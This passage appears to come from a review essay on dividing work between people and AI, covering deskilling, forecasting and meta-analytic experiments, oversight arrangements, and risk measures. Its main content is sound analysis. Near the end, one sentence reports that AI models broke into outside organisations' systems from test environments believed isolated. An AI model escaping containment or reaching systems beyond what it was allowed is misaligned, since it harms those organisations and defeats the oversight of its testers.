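Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI had caused the whole fall, then in about one patient in 17, doctors would have missed adenomas they would previously have found. The fall was still clear after statistical adjustment for differences among patients and among doctors.

Something other than AI may have contributed to the fall, because every centre had AI over the same period. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. Detection with AI was also lower than detection without it had been before, which would be odd if the doctors' dependence on AI were the only change. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They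 may still have been able to recognise adenomas but searched less actively when no marks appeared on the screen. Only a trial comparing centres with and without AI could establish how much of the fall AI caused.

The remedy depends on whether people have lost a habit or a skill. If doctors have stopped searching actively, a reminder or a few examinations without AI might restore the habit. Lost skills need longer practice, and different skills fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand and scan its instruments, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who reported letting their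 minds wander during automated flight did worse on these tasks. Practice should therefore cover decisions as well as movements. For example, a metro controller who takes over a train for an hour should also have to plan how to recover from a fault.

When people are still learning a skill, a machine can leave part of the work to them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but scored 17 per cent lower when they took an exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers solved 127 per cent more practice problems than those with only books and notes, and did about as well as them in the exam.

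### What people have learned from machines

The best evidence that machines can teach experts comes from board games. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the program for ideas that strong players did not already have. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that distinguished the moves it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that human games did not explain well and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

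Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The sample was very small, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Still, these players had little left to learn from other people, and they could apply the ideas without the program's help.

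Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions changed little for decades, then improved after the program AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried. This novelty is the opposite of the early agreement in March's model, probably because the programs brought in ideas from outside the community. A go player can also test a new idea within hours in a game with a clear result, which few business decisions allow.

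Language models can pass knowledge from skilled workers to others. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggested replies from a system trained partly on the best agents' conversations. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, with the largest gains among less skilled and less experienced workers. Agents who had used the system still worked faster during outages than they had before its introduction, so they had probably learned from it.

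The system in that firm resembles March's code because it copies the best people and everyone else copies it. The best agents worked little faster with it and gave slightly worse answers. If they come to rely on its suggestions, the firm will lose its source of new suggestions. Paying them to keep solving problems in their own way would preserve that source, much as slow learners preserve a variety of beliefs in March's model.

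Other studies of language models have also tended to measure learning on only one side. In *DigitalCoach* (2026), people did matched tasks before and after learning to use software with a coach.

| Coach | Sessions | Average before | Average after | Sessions with improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 72 | 33% | 88% | 82% |
| Language model | 36 | 13% | 45% | 58% |

The models' pupils started from a lower level than the other group, so they had more room to improve. Across both kinds of coach, learners improved more in sessions with more diagnosis of their problem and less in sessions with more direct instruction. These correlations come from only 30 sessions and do not show which methods caused the learning.

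In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), people and language models separately played 20 rounds of a guessing game. They could learn from earlier rounds but not from each other. All eight people finished with a higher total score than the best model. Total scores reflect how well the players started as well as how much they improved, and the models are now more than a year old.

Researchers can use a language model to simulate the human learner and run thousands of exchanges cheaply. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts such simulations for finding failures, but not as a substitute for evidence about how people learn. To test mutual learning directly, researchers could have people and models solve new cases separately, before and after working together. In some pairs, both would receive feedback from each other, while in others only the person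 or only the model would. If both the people and the models improved most in the two-way pairs, mutual learning would have added something that one-way teaching does not.

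## Experiments that compare arrangements on the same task

Revilla and Saenz, who helped develop the 2020 framework, later ran a field experiment with colleagues on how far people should intervene in a machine's forecasts (*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, 2023). They worked with a multinational maker of consumer goods and one of its main customers, a large online retailer in China. The maker had to predict how much of each product the retailer would need. It used a neural network together with a standard statistical method for time series, and its 15 forecasters, all with more than four years' experience, could adjust the results at each of six steps.

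| Step | What the system did | What a forecaster could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched the retailer's product codes with the maker's | Checks for missing or mismatched records |
| 2 | Estimated this retailer's share of demand, by region | Promotions, special events, regional habits |
| 3 | Turned that share into a forecast for each product | Corrections based on knowledge of the product category |
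| 4 | Weighed the maker's own forecast against the retailer's | Stock levels, priorities among customers, disruptions |
| 5–6 | Produced a 13-week forecast and released it | Final adjustments, for example after advice from marketing |

The experiment covered all 1,888 products in the retailer's range and ran for 50 weeks, ending in April 2020. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three conditions for the whole period. The system alone forecast 873 products. Forecasters could intervene at steps 2 and 4, the two main ones, for 746 products, and they took part in all six steps for the other 269. The forecasters did not know about the conditions, but they knew that the company was recording their changes.

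The table shows the average forecast error as a proportion of actual demand, with standard errors in brackets. An error of 0.5 means that forecasts were off by half of actual demand on average. Products count as new for six months after launch.

| | No intervention | Partial (two steps) | Full (six steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 (0.09) | 1.00 (0.17) | 1.99 (0.50) |
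| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 (0.07) | 0.92 (0.05) | 2.23 (0.39) |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.55 (0.08) |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 (0.09) | 1.35 (0.08) | 0.78 (0.06) |

Full intervention halved the error of forecasts made 13 weeks ahead for established products but more than doubled it for new ones. For forecasts made two weeks ahead, partial intervention was best for established products, and full intervention was no better than none. For new products, the differences between partial and no intervention could be due to chance at both horizons, so the experiment shows harm only from full intervention.

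An average error of 1.99 must include some forecasts of about three times actual demand or more. A forecast that is too low cannot miss by more than 100 per cent of demand, because the lowest possible forecast is zero. A forecast of 50 units when the retailer needs 10 gives an error of 4, while a forecast of 10 when it needs 50 gives an error of only 0.8. A few forecasters who were too optimistic about slow-selling new products could have produced much of the average error.

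Revilla and colleagues expected people to do badly with new products because people tend to see patterns in random variation and give recent figures too much weight. The system can also draw on sales of related products when it forecasts for new ones. With established products, forecasters know things that the sales history leaves out, such as a change in marketing or a decision to ship from another warehouse. Earlier research suggests that people rely less on the latest figures when they forecast further ahead. The experiment's results are consistent with these explanations, but it did not test them separately.

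Fitting the arrangement to the product made a large difference. About 27 per cent of the products were new. If each condition had that share, the average 13-week error would be 1.44 without intervention, 1.23 with partial intervention and 1.17 with full intervention. Leaving new products to the system and giving established ones full attention would reduce it to 0.85, which is 27 per cent lower than the best single policy. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the arrangements were chosen after the results were known, but it supports the framework's idea that different processes need different arrangements.

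### More open does not mean more human

The evidence supports the framework's specific advice less well. Under that advice, people do more as a process becomes more open, so the foreman becomes a coach and the sentinel becomes a companion. But human input did the most harm in forecasting new products, which is more open than forecasting established ones because nobody yet knows everything that will drive demand.

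The handover rule explains how this can happen, because it compares the person's errors with the machine's, and scarce data increase both. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the system's error was 0.81 for new products and 0.50 for established ones. With full intervention, the errors were 1.99 and 0.55, so people's corrections increased the error much more for new products. A machine's uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to call in a person unless that person has information the machine lacks.

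The results count against giving people more say over each prediction when data are scarce, but that is only part of what the framework recommends. Its open processes include ill-defined problems as well as unknown variables, and this experiment set a clear problem, which was to predict how many units the retailer would need. People might still be better at deciding whether to launch a product at all, or what would count as a success. A coach would also work differently from these forecasters, by revising the system between rounds instead of adjusting individual forecasts.

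### One week in April 2020

Revilla and colleagues analysed only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell early in the pandemic. A 13-week forecast for April 2020 would have been made in January, about when the lockdowns in China began. This timing may have affected the results. Without intervention, the 13-week error was larger for established products (1.59) than for new ones (1.05), although established products are supposed to be more predictable. The system may have been extending sales patterns that the pandemic had just disrupted, while the forecasters knew about the lockdowns and corrected its forecasts.

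If so, people helped because a closed process had suddenly become open, which is nearly the opposite of the published interpretation. The results from the previous 49 weeks could help test this. If full intervention also halved the error for established products in the summer of 2019, the pandemic was not the reason for the improvement.

The researchers kept the full-intervention group small to limit the forecasters' workload. If 27 per cent of its 269 products were new, the finding that people did badly with new products is based on about 73 products. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the two-week error of 1.99 runs from about 1.0 to 3.0. The cap on the group's size also makes it hard to predict the effect of applying full intervention to a firm's whole range. Each forecaster had about 18 full-intervention products on average. With the whole range, each would have 126 and would presumably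 give each product less thought.

The paper's description of the 13-week measure is also confusing. One passage seems to define it as the ratio of forecast to actual demand, so 1 would be a perfect score. Full intervention would then still be the most accurate for established products (0.78) and the least accurate for new ones (2.23), so the main contrast would remain.

The three conditions differed in how many steps people could adjust, but the work always ran through the same steps in the same order, so none of them was cyclic. The system kept learning during the 50 weeks, but Revilla and colleagues did not analyse whether it and the forecasters learned from each other, which they list as a limitation. Full intervention beat the machine alone for established products at 13 weeks, but the experiment cannot show complementarity because nobody forecast without the system, and the forecasters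 might have done just as well by themselves.

### A hundred experiments with advice

A test of complementarity needs three measurements on the same task: the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that reported all three. The review found 106 suitable experiments, with 370 separate results, among 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. If people's test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the person or machine it was compared with.

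| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

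AI helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This baseline is slightly too high, because the higher of two measured averages tends to be an overestimate. If a person and a machine are both truly right 80 per cent of the time, and each measurement is typically off by 2 points, the higher measurement will average about 81. This bias could explain some of the shortfall, but not a gap as wide as −0.54.

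Decision tasks asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks asked for open-ended work such as a text or an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, and it was estimated from only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a machine can take over, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the machine each made the whole decision.

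Whether the human or the machine was better alone mattered more than the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the errors of person and machine were independent, and the pair was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong, exactly one of them would have been right in 48 per cent of the hotel reviews. To reach 69 per cent accuracy overall, people would have had to choose the right answer in about 60 per cent of those cases, whereas always trusting the machine would have given the right answer in 69 per cent of them. With the birds, on the same assumptions, people chose correctly in about 86 per cent of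 such cases, compared with 61 per cent if they had always trusted themselves. People who were good at the task were apparently also good at judging when the machine was wrong.

The review covers a narrow range of arrangements. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, so these people were not sentinels. The experiments typically lasted a single session, which left little time for a cycle. The −0.23 is therefore best read as the average effect of giving people a machine's advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they establish very little.

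Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a sentinel's work. Suppose a sentinel's needless interventions add 100 errors at $10 each over 10,000 cases, lowering accuracy by one percentage point, but she also prevents one accident that would have cost $1 million. In a typical experiment, she would appear to have made the system worse. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include the cost of different errors.

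### The same result with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 review predated today's language models, so newer ones might make better partners. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022–23. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined a larger and more recent collection of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and reached a less hopeful answer. Almost none of those papers had been in their 2024 review.

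| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The lower figure for 2026 does not show that collaboration is getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the average rises to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. A better machine can also help people more while leaving the pair further behind the machine alone. Suppose a person scores 60 alone, her machine 70 and the pair 68. If a new machine scores 85 and the pair 78, her gain grows from 8 points to 18, but the pair is now 7 points behind the machine instead of 2.

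The comparison with the better party uses 54 of the 451 experiments, because most did not measure the AI alone. In those that did, people gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks.

Dividing the work seems to help. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, relative both to people alone and to the better of the two alone. This fits the suggestion in the 2024 review that each side should do only what it does best. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

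AI agents carried out the 2026 review, from finding papers to extracting the figures. A second model from a different company agreed with 90 per cent of a sample of screening decisions and 83 per cent of decisions made on the full text, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers' own checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, so the +0.53 may be too high. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its results probably apply better to models from a year or two ago than to those firms are buying now.

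### Changing who leads

A few experiments keep the task the same and change how people and AI work on it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) reports a writing experiment that comes closest to comparing sentinel and cycle. In one arrangement, called Human Confirmation, the AI came up with the ideas and wrote the text, and the person reviewed and accepted it. In two others, Human Creativity and Copilot, the writer had a more active part. Human Confirmation was efficient, but the stories were less interesting and more alike, and writers were less satisfied and felt less ownership of them.

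Approving every text differs from watching for exceptions, and neither active arrangement let the person and the AI influence each other over many rounds. The experiment still suggests that a person who only approves may contribute little of their own, which matters more in creative work than in running a metro.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 486 people. It compared a language model that rewrote people's ideas with one that offered suggestions or asked questions and left the rewriting to them. Rewriting by the model improved the ideas substantially but made them less diverse. When people did the rewriting, their ideas also improved and remained diverse. In March's terms, rewriting by the model spread good answers but reduced variety. A firm that needs one good slogan might accept less variety, while one that wants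 many different ideas to test would be better off leaving the rewriting to people.

The effect of an arrangement can also depend on the person working in it. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, ran a field experiment with sales experts at a multinational pharmaceutical firm. They sorted the experts into adaptors, who prefer to work within established methods, and innovators, who prefer to change them. They varied work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to match these styles. Sales rose when the arrangement fitted the person. When it did not, sales were lower than in the control group, apparently because people were unsure of their role. All four features changed together, so the experiment cannot show the effect of authority alone. But it does mean that the better of two arrangements in a comparison could depend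 on who takes part.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that answered 13 of them correctly. Some students worked alone with the AI, some discussed each puzzle in a group before seeing its answer, and others saw its answer before the discussion. The AI improved the results of both individuals and groups, but talking to other people helped more. Only six groups took part, too few to compare the two orders reliably.

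No known experiment directly compares a sentinel with a cyclic arrangement. The pricing experiments at Zalando and the bank study by Yang and colleagues concerned who has the final say and where advice comes from, and the MASAI trial varied how many radiologists read a scan. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments. Such tasks are usually too short for learning to show. Berger and colleagues report that, of the ten studies in the 2024 review that told participants the right answers, only three tracked how people's use of AI changed from trial to trial. They also had trial-by-trial data from three studies, in which people learned to follow the better-performing AI only if they had informative signals about when it was right.

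### What a direct test would need

An experiment that compared only a sentinel with a full cycle could not show whether any difference in results came from the shifts of authority or from the learning between rounds. Comparing four arrangements would separate these two effects.

| | Nothing carries over | Each round changes the next |
|---|---|---|
| **Person handles exceptions** | Sentinel | Sentinel whose corrections train the machine |
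| **Authority moves back and forth** | Person and machine take turns | Full cycle |

The framework's sentinel and coach work in processes that differ in both openness and risk. Comparing only those two kinds of process would not show which feature caused any difference in results, so the experiment also needs processes with the other two combinations of openness and risk. A large pharmacy chain could provide all four kinds.

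| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Reordering shampoo | Reordering insulin |
| **Open** | Choosing new cosmetics to stock | Choosing substitutes during a medicine shortage |

Each branch would use one arrangement for all four tasks, with its own copy of the same program. Assigning arrangements by product instead of by branch, as in the retail experiment, would not work, because a manager would carry what she learned as a coach into her work as a sentinel. The chain could keep spare medicines at a depot and have a pharmacist check every substitute, so that a bad decision would count in the results without harming a patient.

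The managers should spend the same time on the work under every arrangement, say five hours a week. Otherwise the experiment, like the retail study, would measure how much people intervened rather than how they intervened. For long AI tasks, *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) similarly compares schedules that have the same number of human checks at different points. Managers should also receive the same information about sales and shortages, because otherwise a cycle might do better only because it gave them better feedback.

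The researchers would have to check that people kept to their roles. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants were supposed to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, but most began by grading the tests themselves. The program could record which orders each manager opened, and the researchers could then compare the branches both by the arrangement they were assigned and by the one they actually followed.

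The result could depend on how long the trial lasts. Suppose the full cycle starts 2 percentage points less accurate than the sentinel, because the machine makes mistakes while it learns, but gains a quarter of a point on it every week. It catches up after 8 weeks and makes up for its early losses after 16. The sentinel would therefore do better in an eight-week trial, but the cycle would do better over a year. Researchers should report results week by week and test how well the managers and the program each decide alone at the start and end. Those tests would show whether either had learned anything, and whether the pair outperformed the better of the two working alone.

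A sentinel is mainly useful for catching rare failures, which might not occur during a trial. The researchers could plant the same faults in every branch, such as a week of corrupted sales data, and count how many the managers caught before an order went out. They should also measure how serious the errors are, since running out of insulin is far worse than overstocking shampoo.

Such a trial would need about 63 branches in each arrangement, or about 250 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two arrangements. Detecting whether that difference varies between types of process could take more. The retail experiment had 1,888 products but only 15 forecasters, which would be far too few. A simulated pharmacy with paid volunteers would be cheaper and could include worse accidents, though people may take a simulated shortage less seriously.

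The framework predicts that the cycle's advantage over the sentinel depends on how open the task is. If the cycle did 6 points better than the sentinel at choosing cosmetics but 2 points worse at reordering shampoo, openness would matter a great deal in choosing between them. If it did 4 points better at both, openness would not help with that choice.

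## How to classify a process and when to change its arrangement

The choice between a sentinel and a coach depends on whether the process is open or closed. Saenz and colleagues define openness and risk in words, without a scale, and accept that people may assess the same process differently. Two managers who disagree about whether choosing cosmetics is an open process would therefore get different recommendations from the framework. A firm can settle some of these disagreements by using its own records to measure openness and risk, at least roughly.

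### Measuring openness

The simplest measure is the share of cases that fall outside the rules. Two people who know the work each decide a random sample of past cases, using only the information the machine would have. They mark a case if no rule covers it, if they need a fact that is missing from the record, or if they cannot say what would count as a right answer. If they mark 15 cases out of 300, the share is about 5 per cent, give or take 2.5 points. If they mark none, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, since the upper limit is then about 3 divided by the sample size. The sample must come from all cases, because the cases the machine handed over don't include those it decided confidently but wrongly.

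A firm can also use its records to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a type it has not seen before. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this, which he credited to Alan Turing. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 2,000 past cases include 30 types that occurred only once, about 1.5 per cent of future cases should be of new types. The estimate depends on how finely the firm sorts its cases and assumes that the future resembles the past.

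That assumption fails when the data drift. Banks check for drift with the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category before (b) and now (a):

index = sum of (a − b) × ln(a/b).

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means the mix of work is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has shifted a lot. Suppose a translation agency's work used to be 80 per cent manuals, 15 per cent safety notices and 5 per cent advertising, and is now 60, 15 and 25 per cent. The index is 0.06 + 0 + 0.32 = 0.38, so a program tuned on the old mix needs retesting.

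The index cannot detect when the correct answers change. If a regulator renames an ingredient, the documents look the same, but last year's correct translation is now wrong. To catch this, the agency has to check the accuracy of a fresh sample from time to time. It would need about 1,100 sentences in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2 to 4 per cent.

### Measuring risk

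The L in the formula for risk, the loss from a bad decision, depends largely on how far an error spreads and how much of the harm anyone can undo. If an error reaches n people before somebody corrects it, does harm h to each, and costs k to correct, and the correction undoes a share v of the harm, then

L = n × h × (1 − v) + k.

A mistranslated instruction might cost each reader $3 in wasted time. If it appears on a support page with 40 readers a day, and someone notices it after five days and fixes it for $20, the loss is 200 × $3 + $20 = $620. If the manufacturer prints the same sentence in 50,000 boxes, and a $40,000 correction notice reaches buyers in time to prevent half the harm, the loss is 25,000 × $3 + $40,000 = $115,000. The sentence is equally hard to translate in both cases, so a firm that rates risk by the difficulty of the text would give them the same rating.

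One error can also cause others. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how one local decision to reschedule a train can affect traffic across a dense railway network. If each delayed train delays m others on average, and m is below 1, one delay leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) delayed trains, including the first. That is two trains when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. The same decision is therefore riskier at rush hour, when m is higher.

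Whether anyone can prevent the harm also depends on time. For power grids, Mussi and colleagues use the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and shifting generation elsewhere takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes to decide. A designer can compare that figure with how long operators actually take. If most operators need 10 minutes to understand an overload, the decision is irreversible in practice.

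European law uses similar tests. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose, and the European Commission can add to its list of high-risk uses. When it does, it must consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Securiti's *Article 7*, a summary of the same provision, also lists how intense the harm is and whether it could affect many people.

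### Translation in all four cells

The translation example from Saenz and colleagues also includes a high-risk case, a delicate negotiation between two governments. A single translation agency could have work in all four cells.

| Material | Process | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Manual for a coffee grinder | Closed, low-risk | The program translates; a foreman checks a sample |
| Dosage instructions for an infusion pump | Closed, high-risk | The program translates; a sentinel receives every sentence with a doubtful term, number or unit |
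| Slogans for a new market | Open, low-risk | The program and a copywriter take turns; she coaches it with the results |
| Talks between two governments | Open, high-risk | An interpreter decides; the program offers past treaty wording and alternatives |

The sentinel's job is the hardest to keep within its cell. The program may not flag a fluent sentence that leaves out the word "not". Because an overdose is so harmful, the handover rule lets the program keep a sentence only if the program is nearly as accurate as the sentinel. Until then, she reads every sentence, which makes her a second reader instead of a sentinel.

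Giving people the final say doesn't make the last cell safe. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in two languages. The Italian text required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign affairs through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed it to. The dispute over this clause, which involved no machines, helped lead to war. A program that compared the two versions clause by clause might have helped an honest negotiator, though it could not have decided which version the parties meant.

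### What should trigger a move

Saenz and colleagues advise firms to let their systems shift between configurations as the environment and human factors change. A companion article, *What does the human face of AI look like* (2020), adds that the scenarios are "not set in stone". Neither source specifies what should prompt a shift, but the measures above can serve as triggers.

The agency can use costs to work out the threshold for a move towards openness. Suppose it translates 10,000 sentences of manuals a month, each error costs $20, and the program mistranslates 30 per cent of the sentences outside its rules. A coach who costs $2,000 a month could reduce that to 10 per cent. If a share x of sentences falls outside the rules, she prevents 2,000x errors and saves $40,000x a month, so she is worth hiring when x is above 5 per cent. To avoid switching back and forth, the agency might bring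 her in at 5 per cent and withdraw her only when the share falls below 3 per cent.

When the risk changes, the trigger for changing the arrangement should be a fact about the work itself, such as a new product that can injure someone or a decision to print text that used to appear only online. Waiting for the error rate to rise would mean waiting for accidents. One such fact is enough to add a sentinel, but removing her takes far more evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sentences, the agency needs to check about 3,000 sentences and find no serious errors.

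Some triggers concern the people involved. If the only translator who can check Finnish leaves, the Finnish dosage instructions are still closed and high-risk, but they no longer have a sentinel. The agency then has to find another translator who can check Finnish or stop the work.

The arrangement can also change for only part of a job. Once two governments have agreed on a clause, copying it into later drafts is closed work that a program can do, while the interpreter concentrates on what is still in dispute. In the retail forecasting experiment, the best arrangement for established products did badly with new ones, which is a practical reason to split a process this way.

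### Two rival matrices

Two later frameworks also sort decisions by risk and one other feature. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) combines three levels of risk with three levels of complexity, meaning how ambiguous and mentally demanding a task is. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, combines risk with ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer. It also divides each decision into framing the problem, acting, and learning from the outcome. The three frameworks look much alike for decisions at the extremes of both features.

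| | Saenz and colleagues (2020) | Afroogh and colleagues (2025) | MIT CISR (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear task, low risk | Machine decides, foreman supervises | AI works autonomously | Automate; a process owner watches for patterns |
| Clear task, high risk | Sentinel intervenes | People oversee the AI | Manage; people handle exceptions and a risk owner improves the system |
| Unclear task, low risk | Authority moves, person coaches | People and AI develop ideas jointly | Enable; people frame the task with AI and do the learning |
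| Unclear task, high risk | Person decides, machine is a peer | Person leads, AI acts as critic | Lead; executives frame and learn, AI supports the action |

All three frameworks give people more responsibility as risk rises. The two newer ones also treat reversibility as a mark of low risk, which the 2020 article leaves implicit. The three frameworks disagree more about the other axis than the table suggests. A chess position is closed, because the player knows every variable and rule, but highly complex. The 2020 framework would leave it to a machine, while the 2025 matrix would have a person and a machine explore it together, although chess programs have long been better than any human. A supplier's one-word reply to an offer is simple to read but open, because its meaning depends on things outside the record.

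The last row contains the sharpest practical conflict. A machine peer learns alongside the expert and a machine critic argues against her, whereas MIT CISR leaves framing and learning to executives. A critic is attractive because the expert forms her own view first, so the machine cannot anchor her. But the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing an AI's findings agreed with it less often even when it was right, so an expert might ignore her critic.

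Afroogh and colleagues add a third consideration, which is what the people involved want. Accuracy isn't always the aim, and parents may prefer to read bedtime stories themselves even if a machine reads well. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that nothing justifies leaving AI out completely. So is a 2023 study by Dai and Singh, which Afroogh and colleagues cite for the view that AI should sometimes play no part in the care of intermediate-risk patients. They also seem to confuse two meanings of risk when they use that study. In a clinic, an intermediate-risk patient is one whose chance of being ill is uncertain, whereas an intermediate-risk task in their matrix is one where mistakes do moderate harm.

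The evidence behind both frameworks is limited. Afroogh and colleagues argue from earlier studies and do not test their matrix. They rely heavily on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that the strongest influence on results was whether the person or the machine performed better alone. None of the three frameworks uses that comparison as an axis, so a manager could place a task correctly in any of them and still give the decision to whichever performs worse.

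MIT CISR bases its matrix on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents at work in early 2026. One agent cut the time needed to select audiences for marketing campaigns by 60 per cent, and others resolve more than 60 per cent of customer questions in the company's app. Managers decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and used this limit to determine which interactions need a person. Each agent has a named owner accountable for its results. These practices are sensible, but the figures do not show whether a different arrangement would have worked better, and interviews with executives are a poor way to learn about failures.

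Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of railway and power-grid operators, also disagree with the 2020 sorting. They want people and AI to learn continuously from each other in power grids, railways and air traffic control, where mistakes can be grave. They admit that real examples are scarce. Their proposal is still compatible with caution, because grid engineers already try out solutions in a simulator before using them. The machine can propose a solution, the engineer can correct it and both can learn. Learning can then be cyclic without making control of the real grid cyclic, because the engineer keeps authority over it.

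### When the classification is wrong

A low-risk process can become high-risk when agents take over more of it, as One NZ's marketing shows. Its teams used agents to draft campaign material, which MIT CISR counts as low-risk because people could correct mistakes before they had consequences. The company is now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR describes this as a move to high-risk decisions, which humans should lead under its own matrix.

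The drafts were low-risk because of the review. A firm that measures risk while someone is checking the work may conclude that the check is unnecessary and remove it, creating the risk that the check had prevented. It should instead rate a process by what would happen if nobody checked the work, and then decide what kind of check the process needs.

Firms can also mistake an open process for a closed one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into outside organisations' systems from test environments that the companies had wrongly believed to be isolated (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The testers had treated the process as closed, but it was open because they had not accounted for one variable, which systems the models could reach.

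Treating a closed process as open is usually a less serious mistake than the reverse, because it mostly wastes experts' time. It can also do harm if people start changing decisions that the machine was making better without them.

### The critique of loops

A firm can also classify a process correctly but describe its arrangement so vaguely that nobody knows what the person does. *Humanwashing*, by four researchers at Swansea and Bristol, compares vague claims of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because they make a system sound safe without showing that anyone controls it.

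The researchers distinguish two meanings of "loop". In engineering, a control loop is a path that returns to its starting point. A sensor takes a reading, a controller decides, a motor acts, and the sensor registers the result. In ordinary speech, keeping someone in the loop only means informing her, usually without expecting her to do anything. The researchers argue that most AI decision systems in use have no loop in the engineering sense, because the outcome of a decision does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information behind it. A firm can use the phrase "in the loop" to suggest control when it offers only information.

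The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify whether the person or the machine goes first, what each of them sees, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it, or whether stopping it changes anything. For example, a firm could use the phrase whether it requires both the person and the machine to approve an action or accepts approval from either one, though requiring both blocks far more bad actions.

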